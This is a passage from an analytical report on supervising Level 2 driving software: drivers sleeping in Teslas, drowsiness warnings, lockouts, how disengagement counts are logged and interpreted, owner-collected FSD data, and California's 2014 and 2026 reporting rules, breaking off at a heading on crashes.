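In August 2026, NBC News reported finding 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted that year. It also found 13 citations issued to drivers in California, according to Popa. One owner told NBC that he sleeps while the software drives and that "as it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away."

This is what one would expect if people trust software more as it fails less often. But it is one man's opinion, and the videos provide very little evidence of how common his habit is. Modern Action's *Tesla Owners Increasingly Napping While Driving* (2026) presents the habit as a growing trend, but the count cannot establish that.

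Estimating how often drivers sleep requires knowing how many trips the videos were drawn from and what share of sleeping drivers end up in a video. The 43 videos would represent 43,000 trips with a sleeping driver if one such trip in 1,000 is filmed and posted, but only 430 if one in ten is. Some drivers may be pretending to sleep to attract viewers, which would make the true number smaller. The 17 videos from 2026 might reflect more sleeping, more cars with the software or more people looking for something to film.

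A video may not show which software was running. Carscoops describes a clip of a driver nodding off in a Tesla Model X but says it is unclear whether FSD Supervised or the more basic Autopilot was on.

The videos are more useful as evidence that the safeguards can fail, which one genuine case is enough to show. If a driver sleeps for several minutes while the car continues at motorway speed, its monitoring has missed something it was supposed to detect. A ten-second clip doesn't show such a failure, because the car may have warned the driver just after the recording stopped.

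Tesla could measure how often drivers close their eyes much better than any journalist could, since its cars already monitor drivers' eyes. It could report how often the software detects closed eyes per million miles, and have people check a random sample of trips to estimate how many cases the software misses. The check is essential because the reported rate would leave out drivers the camera missed, and some drivers told NBC that they had evaded it.

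### "Stay focused with FSD"

The NBC report prompted Illinois congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi to write to Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy in September 2026. *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (Office of Raja Krishnamoorthi, 2026) quotes the letter at length. Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's cabin camera, including when something obstructs it, and what Tesla had told the agency about how often drivers disengage. He also asked what findings would lead NHTSA to treat the monitoring as a safety defect, and requested a reply by September 30.

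Krishnamoorthi also objects to messages that WIRED reported in a Tesla software update. One reads "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD." Another suggests FSD to a driver who has drifted out of the lane. Krishnamoorthi considers the second message more defensible when the driver is alert. He argues that suggesting FSD to a drowsy driver encourages people to use software that needs supervision just when they may be least able to supervise it.

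Whether the message does harm depends on what drivers would have done without it. Suppose a drowsy driver has one unit of crash risk when driving by hand, half a unit with FSD on, and none if they stop to rest. If 80 of 100 drowsy drivers would have continued by hand and 20 would have stopped, a message that persuades all 100 to continue with FSD lowers their combined risk from 80 units to 50. If 40 would have continued by hand and 60 would have stopped, the same message raises it from 40 units to 50.

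These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real ones. The assumption that FSD halves the risk is especially doubtful for drivers who may fall asleep, because they are supposed to catch the software's mistakes. Tesla could avoid much of the problem by suggesting a place to rest, as Euro NCAP allows, and letting drowsy drivers use the software to get there.

### Should carmakers relax the warnings?

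Carmakers argue that strict warnings annoy drivers and lead some to switch the software off. A driver who wants to read a message may then do so while steering by hand, which is probably more dangerous than reading it with the software on. Critics reply that with lenient warnings, drivers are more likely to misuse the software and learn not to take the rules seriously.

Tesla has moved more than once to relax its driver monitoring. Around the start of 2023, Elon Musk promised an update that would let some FSD Beta users turn off the warnings to hold the wheel, Teslarati reported. In May 2025 the company scaled back its eye tracking, according to InsideEVs. Critics called the change dangerous, while some owners had complained of constant warnings even when they were fully focused on the road.

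Musk has also said that owners will be able to text while FSD drives. Texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly all of the US (Fortune, 2025). Statements like this may weaken warnings even if the software stays the same, because a driver who hears from the chief executive that texting is fine has less reason to take a warning about it seriously.

The owners have some reason to complain, since the cars in the IIHS study often warned drivers who already had a hand on the wheel. But false warnings are a reason to use better sensors. A carmaker that replaces a torque sensor with a good camera can warn attentive drivers less often without giving inattentive drivers more time to look away.

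There is also some evidence that ordinary warnings annoy people less than carmakers fear. In *Habits, attitudes and expectations of regular users of partial driving*, Mueller and colleagues at IIHS surveyed regular users of GM's Super Cruise, Tesla's Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Many found attention warnings only mildly annoying and disliked lockouts far more. The survey probably understates the annoyance, however, because it would have missed people who stopped using the software over the warnings.

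The argument about drivers switching off the software also depends on their being safer with it on, which the NTSB doubts. If the NTSB is right, an attentive driver who gets annoyed and drives by hand loses some convenience and little or no safety, but that driver is less safe if Tesla is right that FSD prevents many crashes. A carmaker could test the argument by giving randomly chosen drivers stricter warnings and measuring how much they use the software, how often they handle a phone with it on or off, and how often they crash.

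### Alternatives to warnings

The NTSB considers it better to design software that keeps drivers involved than to rely on telling them to pay attention. One way to keep them involved is shared steering, which lets drivers adjust the car's path without switching the software off. The Verge Today (2024) reported that in an IIHS survey, people whose cars allowed this were 40 to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous.

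The survey measured what people said they would do, and drivers who like to steer may choose cars that let them. Still, shared steering could plausibly keep drivers engaged by letting them feel that the car is imperfect. The NTSB cites research in which software that shared the steering kept to the centre of the lane less precisely, and drivers were more engaged. This works only while drivers hold the wheel, so it offers little in a hands-free system. BlueCruise allowed shared steering, but neither of the Ford drivers used it before the crash. In the Volvo experiment, holding the wheel did not prevent drivers from hitting the obstacle.

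Narrower operating conditions can prevent some failures. The NTSB praised Ford for allowing hands-free driving only on certain mapped motorways. That restriction didn't prevent the crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia, because both happened on roads where Ford allowed hands-free driving.

Limiting the cars' speed might have helped more. Ford's cars had a feature that adjusts the cruising speed to the posted limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it, or set it to allow 20 mph over the limit. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 72 mph needs about 2.6 times the distance to brake as one at 45. The NTSB concluded that the collision warning and emergency braking would have been more likely to help in Philadelphia if the car had been going 45 mph. It recommended that Ford require emergency braking to be on while BlueCruise is in use and stop the software from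 speeding excessively.

Such limits would make the software less useful, and some drivers would choose a competitor with fewer. They might also help indirectly, because a car that hands back control at every set of roadworks reminds the driver that the software has limits. Such reminders seemed to help the drivers in the Munich simulator.

Lockouts are closer to warnings, but they have a consequence that the driver notices. Drivers who had never used Autopilot learned to avoid lockouts within a month, and most never had one. Lockouts may be most useful for the few drivers who repeatedly ignore everything else. One driver in the IIHS study had 12 and responded faster over time. Three drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on after a lockout, so they may not have understood what had happened.

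The disadvantage of a lockout is that it makes the least attentive drivers steer for themselves. A driver who was using a phone because the software was driving may then put it down. A driver who was falling asleep needs to stop driving, and the car should warn them to do so when it disables the software.

A Level 3 system does not require the driver to watch constantly, so inattention is no longer misuse. The carmaker must then build software that detects nearly all of its own failures in time to alert the driver.

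Suppose Level 2 software makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles and the driver fails to correct a tenth of them, which leaves one uncorrected error every 100,000 miles. To be equally safe when the driver stops watching, the software can make a dangerous error without warning only once every 100,000 miles. It therefore has to become ten times more reliable to replace even a fairly inattentive supervisor, assuming the driver responds in time to every request to take over.

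Carmakers can make this easier by limiting Level 3 to slow traffic on mapped motorways, where errors are rarer and less severe. The driver still has to stay awake and able to take over, so the car needs to monitor them even there. Level 3 would let a driver legally read a message, but it would not let the owner who spoke to NBC nap.

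## What a count of disengagements measures

Companies, journalists and investors often judge driving software by its miles per disengagement, the number of miles a fleet drove in automated mode divided by the number of disengagements. This figure depends on decisions by drivers and the company as well as on the software, because a disengagement is counted only if a driver or the software ends automated driving, someone logs it, and someone at the company decides that it qualifies.

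### From the road to the spreadsheet

*Developing IncidentUIdroid* (Mehta, Chkhaidze and Wang, 2020) describes how test crews at the chipmaker Nvidia logged takeovers. The three were students who spent seven weeks at Nvidia rebuilding the crews' logging app. A test car carried a pilot at the wheel and a co-pilot with a touchscreen.

Suppose the car edges towards a parked van and the pilot grabs the wheel. The driving software detects the takeover and shows a survey on the screen. The co-pilot enters a cause, such as a safety issue or the end of the drive, along with the car's position and how uncomfortable the manoeuvre felt. The car will not drive itself again until the co-pilot submits the survey.

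If the car does something unpleasant but the pilot lets it continue, the co-pilot can press a green button to log an "event" instead of a disengagement. One crew might therefore record a lurch as a disengagement, while another crew with a more patient pilot records the same lurch as an event.

Blocking the software until the survey is complete makes the survey hard to skip. It also means every takeover takes up some of the crew's time, which could make a pilot slightly more willing to wait before taking over.

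Company staff decide whether a takeover belongs in the annual report to the state. The California DMV's form, *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2020), has one row per disengagement, where the company enters the date, the vehicle, whether a driver was present, who or what started the disengagement, the type of road and a description of the cause. A separate table lists each vehicle's automated miles by month.

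The form has no column for severity, software version or the result of a simulation. It also does not divide miles by type of road, so an outsider can count a company's freeway disengagements but cannot calculate their rate per freeway mile.

### Why drivers and software disengage

| Type of takeover | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System-initiated | The software detects a problem and hands over | The planning software takes too long to choose a path |
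| Safety-driven | The driver prevents a crash or a traffic violation | The car starts to run a red light |
| Precautionary | The driver fears trouble that might not have come | A cyclist wobbles near the car |
| Routine | The driver takes over for reasons unrelated to danger | The test drive ends |

California's DMV wrote that its definition of a disengagement was meant to keep "each common or routine disengagement" out of companies' reports, according to a Waymo report quoted in WonderHowTo's *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition*. The Robot Report notes that, in practice, each company decides what counts as a disengagement.

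A system-initiated disengagement is often a precaution rather than the most serious type of disengagement. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, explains in Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) that modern software constantly checks itself, and that when a check fails, other code usually handles the problem. During testing, engineers still prefer the car to hand over control, to be safe.

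The hardest distinction to make is between safety-driven and precautionary takeovers, because the driver has to act before anyone knows how the situation would have ended. Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, studied California's reports for 2022 and 2023 for the US Department of Transportation. Drivers started about 86% of the disengagements, many out of caution, because companies had told them to take over if they had any doubt. That is the right instruction for a test driver, but it means the count includes many takeovers that prevented nothing.

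A company can try to find out which takeovers mattered by replaying the recorded scene in a simulator and letting the software carry on. Templeton lists four things the replay might show. The driver may have worried about nothing. The car may have been about to do something undesirable but harmless, or something dangerous, such as drifting out of its lane, when nobody was there to hit. Or it may have been about to hit something or someone, causing anything from a scrape to a death.

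For an early report to California, Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, simulated what would have happened if drivers had not taken over in 69 cases where they did so for safety. The car made contact with something in 13 of the simulations. In two of those it hit traffic cones, and in three Google blamed another driver. The same driving would give a count of 69 if a company reported every safety takeover, or 13 if it reported only those that would have ended in contact.

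Khan and colleagues write that Waymo leaves out disengagements when its simulations show that nothing bad would have happened. This makes Waymo's count a better guide to danger, but harder to compare with that of a company that reports every cautious takeover.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles and lists both actual contacts and those that, in simulation, would have followed if the driver had not taken over. The simulated contacts show what the driver prevented, which a plain count of disengagements does not.

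A simulator relies on assumptions about what other people would have done if the driver had not taken over. If its pedestrians jump back more readily than real ones, it will classify some necessary takeovers as unnecessary. Usually, the company that benefits from this error also built the simulator.

### California's figures for 2025

The last full year of reports under California's old rules covered December 2024 to November 2025. *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release from the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, gives totals for three companies based on the DMV's data. The last two columns below are calculated from those totals.

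| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 39,000 to 99,000 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 16,600 to 22,400 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 570 to 735 |

The range in the last column allows for chance variation. If disengagements happen independently and at a steady average rate, their number over a given distance follows a Poisson distribution. If Zoox's true rate were one disengagement every 39,000 miles, it would expect about 31 over its mileage and have only about a 2.5% chance of recording 20 or fewer. At one every 99,000 miles, it would expect about 12 and have about a 2.5% chance of recording 20 or more. Any rate between these two fits Zoox's 20 disengagements reasonably well.

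The three ranges do not overlap, so luck alone probably doesn't explain why Zoox's figure is three times Waymo's. But the real ranges are likely to be wider than the ones in the table, because disengagements tend to cluster. One bad software release or confusing junction can cause several in a week.

Consumer Watchdog misread an average when it wrote in a headline that Nuro "could not go" 700 miles without human intervention. Under the same Poisson assumptions, about a third of the stretches between Nuro's disengagements would have been longer than 700 miles.

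In 2024 Nuro reported 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles, or one every 2,044 miles, so its miles per disengagement fell by more than two-thirds in a year. That drop is too large to be explained by chance. Nuro was also preparing a new robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid. Its software may have got worse, or the company may have been adapting the software to a new vehicle, testing in harder places or telling its drivers to be more careful. The totals fit any of these explanations.

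### Why the ranking misleads

California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) states that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". One reason is that companies drive on different roads. In the invented example below, a company improves its software by 20% on both city streets and motorways but moves much of its testing into the city.

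| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| City miles | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| City miles per disengagement | 100 | 120 |
| Motorway miles | 90,000 | 50,000 |
| Motorway miles per disengagement | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| All disengagements | 190 | 458 |
| Overall miles per disengagement | 526 | 218 |

The software is better everywhere, but the overall figure falls by more than half. A company could produce the opposite result by moving its cars to the motorway.

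Even on fixed routes, the surroundings affect how often a driver takes over. In *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics*, Paz, Lai and colleagues (2020) ran a self-driving mail cart along two routes at the University of California San Diego, with the same safety driver making every takeover. The cart averaged 414 metres between takeovers in summer and 283 in autumn, a drop they attribute to the students' return. Changes to the software may also have contributed.

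Paz and colleagues recommend reporting the time between takeovers as well as the distance, separately for each type of road. Time matters because the distance depends on speed. If drivers take over once an hour in both a car going 60 mph and one going 15 mph, the faster car travels four times as far between takeovers.

Companies also give drivers different instructions. Apple filed about 73% of California's disengagement reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023, according to Khan and colleagues. Its software may have been poor, but a company that reports nearly every takeover will also file a large share of the state's reports.

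The reports also leave out much of the driving by the most capable systems. California did not require disengagement reports for cars operating under a deployment permit, such as commercial robotaxis. Cars drove about 4.5 million miles under testing permits in the year to November 2024, including 552,895 driverless miles, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Nobody was at the wheel to take over during the driverless miles, so they can't be compared with miles that had a test driver.

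This probably explains why Waymo drove fewer miles per disengagement in 2025 than in 2020, although by 2025 it was carrying passengers in cars without drivers. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) reported 29,945 miles per disengagement for 2020, and the 2025 figure is 36% lower. Once a company trusts its software on familiar streets, it no longer needs test drivers there. The miles it still drives with them are more likely to involve new cities, new vehicles or new software. Waymo's 2025 figure may therefore describe its hardest testing, so it may not be comparable with Zoox's.

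### How inattention improves the figure

A test driver can record a failure only after noticing it. Leaving aside precautionary takeovers and the disengagements that software starts by itself:

recorded disengagements = failures × chance that the driver notices × chance that someone logs it

All the numbers in the table are invented. They describe a hypothetical fleet that drives 100,000 miles, with a crew that logs everything the driver notices.

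| | Attentive drivers | Inattentive drivers, same software | Inattentive drivers, better software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Chance of noticing | 95% | 60% | 60% |
| Recorded disengagements | 9.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Miles per disengagement | 10,500 | 16,700 | 33,300 |

The software is the same in the first two columns, but miles per disengagement rise by 58% in the second because the drivers became inattentive. This makes the company look safer even though its test cars have become more dangerous.

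The third column shows the more realistic worry, since people tend to watch less closely when software fails less often. In that case, the software has become twice as good but the published figure has more than tripled, so inattention tends to exaggerate real progress.

Crews may also log fewer of the failures they notice if managers criticise them for high counts or if the survey takes too long.

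Most unnoticed failures don't cause a crash. For example, the car may drift out of its lane on an empty road and drift back. If Uber's test driver in the Tempe crash looked down as often on earlier trips as she did before the crash, the software could have made mistakes on those trips that nobody recorded.

Nervous drivers raise the count by taking over as a precaution. A company could therefore lower its count by hiring calmer or less alert drivers, even if its software did not improve.

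Companies can estimate how many failures their drivers miss by looking for failures in a second way, such as having reviewers study the cars' recordings without knowing when the driver took over. Suppose drivers recorded 60 failures and reviewers found 50, including 40 that the drivers had also recorded. The drivers caught 80% of the failures the reviewers found. If they caught the same share of all failures, there were about 75 in total. This estimate is probably too low, because drivers and reviewers are likely to miss the same subtle errors.

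### What researchers found in the California reports

Researchers have analysed the California reports since the programme began in 2014, but a few companies filed most of them. Khan and colleagues summarise a study by Boggs and colleagues that counted 159,840 disengagements in about 3.7 million miles up to November 2018, or one every 23 miles. Apple and Uber filed about 147,000 of the reports and gave the same explanation for every takeover by a driver. Boggs and colleagues removed those reports, along with several other groups and any reports that gave no usable information on what caused the disengagement or who or what started it, which left 5,731.

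The studies agree that drivers start most disengagements:

| Study | Years of reports | Share started by drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Boggs and colleagues | 2014 to 2018 | 75% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2014 to 2020 | More than 80% |
| Kohanpour and colleagues | 2019 to 2022 | 77% |
| Khan and colleagues | 2022 to 2023 | 86% |

The differences between these shares are weak evidence of a trend, because the researchers cleaned the data differently and the mix of companies kept changing.

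The causes are much less certain. In *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021) used a language model to sort 14,282 reports and traced more than 75% of the disengagements to errors in how the system perceived its surroundings, located itself, planned its path or controlled the car. But some of the entries they reproduce are close to useless, such as Volkswagen's "Planner not ready" and Uber's "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion".

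Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban's *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (2025) attributes 39% of disengagements to "operator takeover", its largest category of cause. This category shows that the operator took over, but not why.

California's rules (*Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.50*) required a description detailed enough for a non-technical person to understand. Companies often met this requirement with stock sentences. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, found only 312 different descriptions in the 6,584 reports for 2023. Ward also cites researchers who tried to turn the reports into virtual test scenarios and found that many contained too little information to reconstruct what had happened.

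Khan and colleagues sorted the 2022 and 2023 reports by the part of the system that failed. Wrong predictions of what other road users would do were the most common failure, averaging 24% of reports, followed by planning at 21%. Planning fell from 30% of reports in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while prediction rose from 19% to 30%. Khan and colleagues point out that some companies had joined or left the programme, and others had changed their software, their routes or the way they described causes. The whole industry is unlikely to have fixed its planning in a year.

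Boggs and colleagues found that when a disengagement happened, the software was less likely to have started it on a street than on a freeway. This finding concerns who ended automated driving, not how often disengagements happened per mile. Ward takes it to suggest that city streets pose fewer unforeseen challenges for the software, but drivers may instead take over sooner on a busy street, before the software detects a problem.

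Evidence about trends in disengagements is mixed. Ward cites a review of reports up to 2019 that found system-initiated disengagements became rarer as companies gained experience, while the rate of driver takeovers stayed high. Boggs and colleagues, whose data ended a year earlier, found that system-initiated disengagements had become slightly more common relative to driver-initiated ones.

### Owners' counts for FSD Supervised

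Tesla does not have to report FSD Supervised disengagements to California, because the software is Level 2. The company tracks them but has never published the data, according to Electrek. The best-known substitute is the FSD Community Tracker, a website that collects reports from volunteer owners. These reports cover a tiny fraction of Tesla's cars, but Elon Musk has shared the site's results approvingly.

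Owners log problems on the car's touchscreen as they drive and upload them later, and the tracker's site recognises its top contributors every week, according to Fortune (July 2025). Owners class a disengagement as critical if it was a safety issue, such as avoiding an accident or stopping the car from running a red light, and as non-critical if it involved a wrong lane or a courtesy to another driver. A light tap on the accelerator does not count as a disengagement. The tracker relies on the owner's opinion of whether a takeover mattered, whereas Waymo uses a simulator to judge this.

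Roth, in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, a blog post, extracted the tracker's data up to June 2026, including records from 387 owners.

| FSD version | Miles per critical disengagement |
|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | 128 |
| 11.4.4 | 208 |
| 12.6.4 | 209 |
| 13.2.9 | 395 |
| 14.2.2.5 | 1,051 |
| All of version 14, June 2026 | 1,950 |

The rise is large enough that the software has very probably improved, but the exact figures are less dependable. In July 2025 Fortune gave about 340 miles per critical disengagement for version 13.2.9; Roth later gave 395. Electrek reported that the tracker had about 40,000 miles of data for that version. At 340 miles each, that would be about 118 critical disengagements, and chance alone could produce a figure anywhere from roughly 280 to 410 miles.

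The figure for version 14.1 was based on less data. It first reached 9,300 city miles per critical disengagement, then fell sharply when Tesla released version 14.2 widely. Roth argues that it fell because the peak had come from a few drives by owners with early access, and not, as some people concluded, because the software had got much worse. With so few critical disengagements, one more can halve the figure.

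Roth's explanation of the peak is convincing, but the case against the alternatives is weaker. Tesla had offered version 14.2 as a free trial to about 1.5 million cars, so inexperienced users might have lowered the figure. Roth rejects this because leaving out owners with under 50 miles changed the share of drives without a critical disengagement by at most half a percentage point. But a fall of half a point, from 99% to 98.5%, would raise the share of drives with a critical disengagement by half, from 1% to 1.5%. Someone on a free trial can also drive 50 miles in a couple of days, so the cutoff could miss some inexperienced users.

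Roth also compared the same owners on versions 13 and 14. Only 17 had enough data, and 12 of them did at least as well on version 14. To qualify, an owner needed at least one critical disengagement on each version, which excludes the owners for whom version 14 worked best, those who had none on it. The comparison is some evidence against a general decline, but 17 owners are too few to rule one out.

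The volunteers are not typical Tesla owners. Roth describes them as mostly experienced and motivated, and they choose where to use the software and what to report. It's hard to know which way this biases the result. Enthusiasts may excuse mistakes that would alarm other people, or they may seek out difficult junctions to test each update. Someone who logs every problem is also probably watching the road more closely than an ordinary owner, and problems that occur while a driver is asleep don't get logged.

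Miles per critical intervention also depend on the type of road. Fortune (2025) reported in January that the tracker's figure for city driving was just 40 miles, up from 21. Anyone quoting a combined figure should therefore also give the share of city miles.

Roth projects that FSD will reach about 48,000 miles per critical disengagement around 2031, which is Roth's estimate of Waymo's level when it removed its safety drivers. The comparison has little value because Waymo's figure came from trained drivers and the company's own reporting rules, while Tesla's comes from volunteers. The projection is also based on six data points, and by 2032 the top of its 90% range is about 100 times the bottom.

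Version 15 is too new to appear in Roth's data. Electrek's estimate of roughly 50,000 miles between critical interventions is close to the tracker's 1,950 miles multiplied by 25, the improvement Tesla claims. If Electrek calculated it that way, the estimate is not independent evidence for Tesla's claim.

By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, volunteers would have to log 150,000 miles without a critical disengagement to support a figure of 50,000 miles per critical disengagement with 95% confidence. That is nearly four times the mileage that Electrek reported for version 13.2.9. Tesla could supply the data from its fleet very quickly if it chose to publish it.

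### Comparing a company with itself

Disengagement counts are more useful to the company that collects them than to outsiders. The company knows where its cars drove, what it told its drivers and which software was running, and it can keep some of these the same from one count to the next.

Waymo (2019) reported that its miles per disengagement in California rose from 5,595 in 2017 to 11,017 in 2018. Given its mileage, that works out to about 63 disengagements in 2017 and 110 in 2018, enough that chance is unlikely to explain the increase. Waymo presented the increase as evidence that its cars were getting better at handling a wide variety of situations.

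In the same post, Waymo argued that disengagements in new territory are "actually a good thing", because they reveal problems its engineers can fix. That is reasonable, but it lets the company present either a fall or a rise in disengagements as progress. Outsiders can't judge either claim without knowing how the routes changed.

Very large changes are informative even without that detail. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) lists 58 disengagements for Zoox in 97,780 miles over the two years to November 2019, or one every 1,686 miles. The 2025 figure is 36 times as high. Zoox may have changed its routes and reporting since then, but such changes are unlikely to account for most of the difference.

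Hong and colleagues also suggest a better method than comparing annual averages. They model how the rate of disengagements changes over time, adjusting for how far each car drove each month and allowing for differences between cars. An engineer could use such a model to see whether the rate fell after an update or had already been falling.

Engineers can often learn more from individual disengagements than from the total count. Waymo told Automotive Fleet that it can turn one disengagement into hundreds or thousands of simulated variations, changing details such as the position and speed of other road users. It can then look for the underlying cause and check that a fix works beyond the original case.

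A company that wants to compare two versions of its software should drive both on the same routes, with the same instructions to drivers and the same rules for logging. It should count each type of takeover separately and have someone check a sample of recordings for failures that the drivers missed.

As software improves, disengagements become rarer and further progress gets harder to measure. If the count over a test falls from 20 to 10 after an update, the 95% confidence intervals for the expected number are about 12 to 31 and 5 to 18. These overlap, so the company can't be confident that the update helped, let alone that it halved the failures. The company could drive many more miles to find out, but it may have changed the software again by then. Less serious problems, such as those that Nvidia's co-pilots log with the green button, accumulate faster and could reveal a change sooner,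 but only if they become rarer for the same reasons as the dangerous ones.

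## What California requires companies to report

Disengagement counts became the usual measure of driving software largely because California required companies to report them. In April 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) replaced that requirement with reports on narrower events, such as system failures and hard braking. The new reports leave out many harmless takeovers, but they may also leave out some dangerous ones.

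### The rule from 2014 to 2026

California's first testing rules took effect on September 16, 2014, according to *Definitions* in the California Code of Regulations. Every company with a testing permit had to record its disengagements and, by January 1 each year, report those from the 12 months ending November 30. A new company's first report covered the period from the date of its permit to November 30 of the following year, so the DMV could receive it almost two years after issuing the permit.

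The California Code of Regulations section *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode either "when a failure of the autonomous technology is detected" or when safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. A later version added driverless cars, which had a reportable disengagement when the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required someone to deactivate the software.

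The original version of the regulation also required companies to report how long the driver took to assume control after an alert, which was the reports' only direct measurement of the driver. Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014) reproduced the full text, including this requirement, but the version in force in 2024 no longer contained it.

Companies did not have to report disengagements in simulation, on private roads, in testing outside the state or with any system below Level 3, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). They also did not have to report disengagements during commercial service, which runs under a separate deployment permit.

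The old rule on disengagement reports appears under three section numbers. It was section 227.46 in 2014 and section 227.50 in the code as it stood in September 2024. The DMV called it 227.56 in its February 2026 announcement and used both 227.50 and 227.56 in its statement of reasons for the new rules. The number 227.56 probably comes from the DMV's 2025 draft, which renumbered many sections. In the rules now in force, section 227.50 covers hearings and section 227.56 contains the replacement for disengagement reports.

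### Did the old rule cover routine takeovers?

The old rule did not cover every switch to manual, although the California DMV says in that statement of reasons that the rule covered "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". A driver who switches to manual because the shift is over has not detected a failure, and safety does not require the switch, so the old definition did not include it. The DMV had explained years earlier that it wrote the definition to exclude routine disengagements.

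It is less clear whether precautionary takeovers must be reported. A driver who brakes because a child might step into the road could reasonably say that safe operation required it, even if the child stays on the pavement. Companies told their drivers to take over when in doubt, and many reported the resulting takeovers.

The DMV's description therefore fits what some companies filed better than what the rule required. This suggests a milder remedy. The DMV could have kept the old definition and required companies to label each takeover as routine, precautionary or necessary, which would have preserved a record going back to 2014.

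### What companies report now

The California DMV announced its new rules on April 28, 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The rules set separate requirements for cars being tested and cars in commercial service.

| Report | During testing | In commercial service |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable system failures | Monthly, for cars with a test driver | Quarterly, for Level 3 cars |
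| Immobilizations | Monthly, for driverless cars | Quarterly, for Level 4 and 5 cars |
| Miles in autonomous mode | Monthly, for all test cars | Quarterly, for all cars |
| Hard braking | Monthly, for all test cars | No regular report |
| Crashes | By the federal deadlines | By the federal deadlines |

Section 227.56 of the California DMV's testing rules requires companies to report each time a test driver takes over in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", or reportable system failure. This category is the direct successor to the disengagement. It covers any malfunction in the driving software or elsewhere in the vehicle that prevents the software from reliably doing its part of the driving on a sustained basis.

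The company gives the date and time, the coordinates and a plain-language description of the cause. It must sort causes into categories such as software, hardware, weather, construction and the actions of other road users. The coordinates have four decimal places, which locates the car to within about 11 metres, so an outsider with the data could identify the junction where the software had trouble.

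Companies must report these failures regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened next. They can therefore no longer leave out takeovers when a simulation showed no harm, a practice researchers attributed to Waymo.

Companies do not have to report the software version, the driver's response time or whether the car gave an alert. Without knowing whether there was an alert, a reader cannot tell failures that the software detected from those that only the driver noticed, which are far more dangerous if the driver stops watching. The old form did at least record who or what started each disengagement.

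Section 227.58 covers immobilizations, which are roughly cases where a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive it away, on the spot or remotely. The company must report how long the car was stopped, the speed limit, what the company tried first and how the car was moved. It must also state whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene or stopped on rail tracks, and whether several of its cars got stuck within 50 metres of each other.

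Section 227.60 requires companies to report the miles each car drove in autonomous mode, with driverless testing listed separately from testing with a driver. Dividing these miles by the number of reportable system failures gives miles per failure, a successor to miles per disengagement. Outsiders still cannot calculate this for city streets alone, because companies do not have to report where they drove the miles.

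These three reports are due on the first business day on or after the 15th of the following month. A company with nothing to report must file a report saying so, which lets the DMV tell an uneventful month from a missing report.

### Hard braking

Hard braking is the only new measure with a purely numerical definition. Under section 227.66, a company must report an event when all of these are true:

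- The driving software, in autonomous mode, brakes the car on a public road with a posted limit of at least 35 mph.
- The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, or about 7 mph.
- It decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second.

A car that brakes steadily at 6 metres per second squared meets the speed condition after half a second. The rule therefore doesn't cover very brief jabs at the brakes. It also doesn't cover firm stops that are gentler than that.

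Companies can count hard-braking events from the car's own data, without relying on the test driver to notice anything. This is an advantage over counting disengagements, because an inattentive driver can lower the number of takeovers by missing failures but cannot lower the number of hard-braking events that way.

A high count is still difficult to interpret, because braking hard for a child who runs into the road is good driving. The report helps by including the object the software perceived, its distance and the speed at which the car was closing on it. Distance divided by closing speed gives the time left before a collision if that speed stays constant. A car 12 metres from an object and closing at 10 metres per second has 1.2 seconds left and probably needs to brake hard. At 80 metres and 5 metres per second, it has 16 seconds and probably doesn't need to.

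A company may answer "no recognized object", and a cluster of those answers would suggest that the software is braking for nothing. But the company reports what the software perceived, so if the software mistook a shadow for a vehicle, the company will enter "another vehicle".

The 35 mph threshold excludes many residential streets and school zones, where limits are usually lower. The DMV explains that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads, which is true of rear-end collisions. The threshold also means that the data will contain little about how the software behaves on the streets where it meets the most pedestrians. The DMV had planned to require companies to explain each event and what they did to fix it, but dropped this because companies would have had to review the events by hand.

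The report is due by the 30th of the following month. For a company with a new permit, the first report covers driving from 60 days after the permit was issued.

### Crashes

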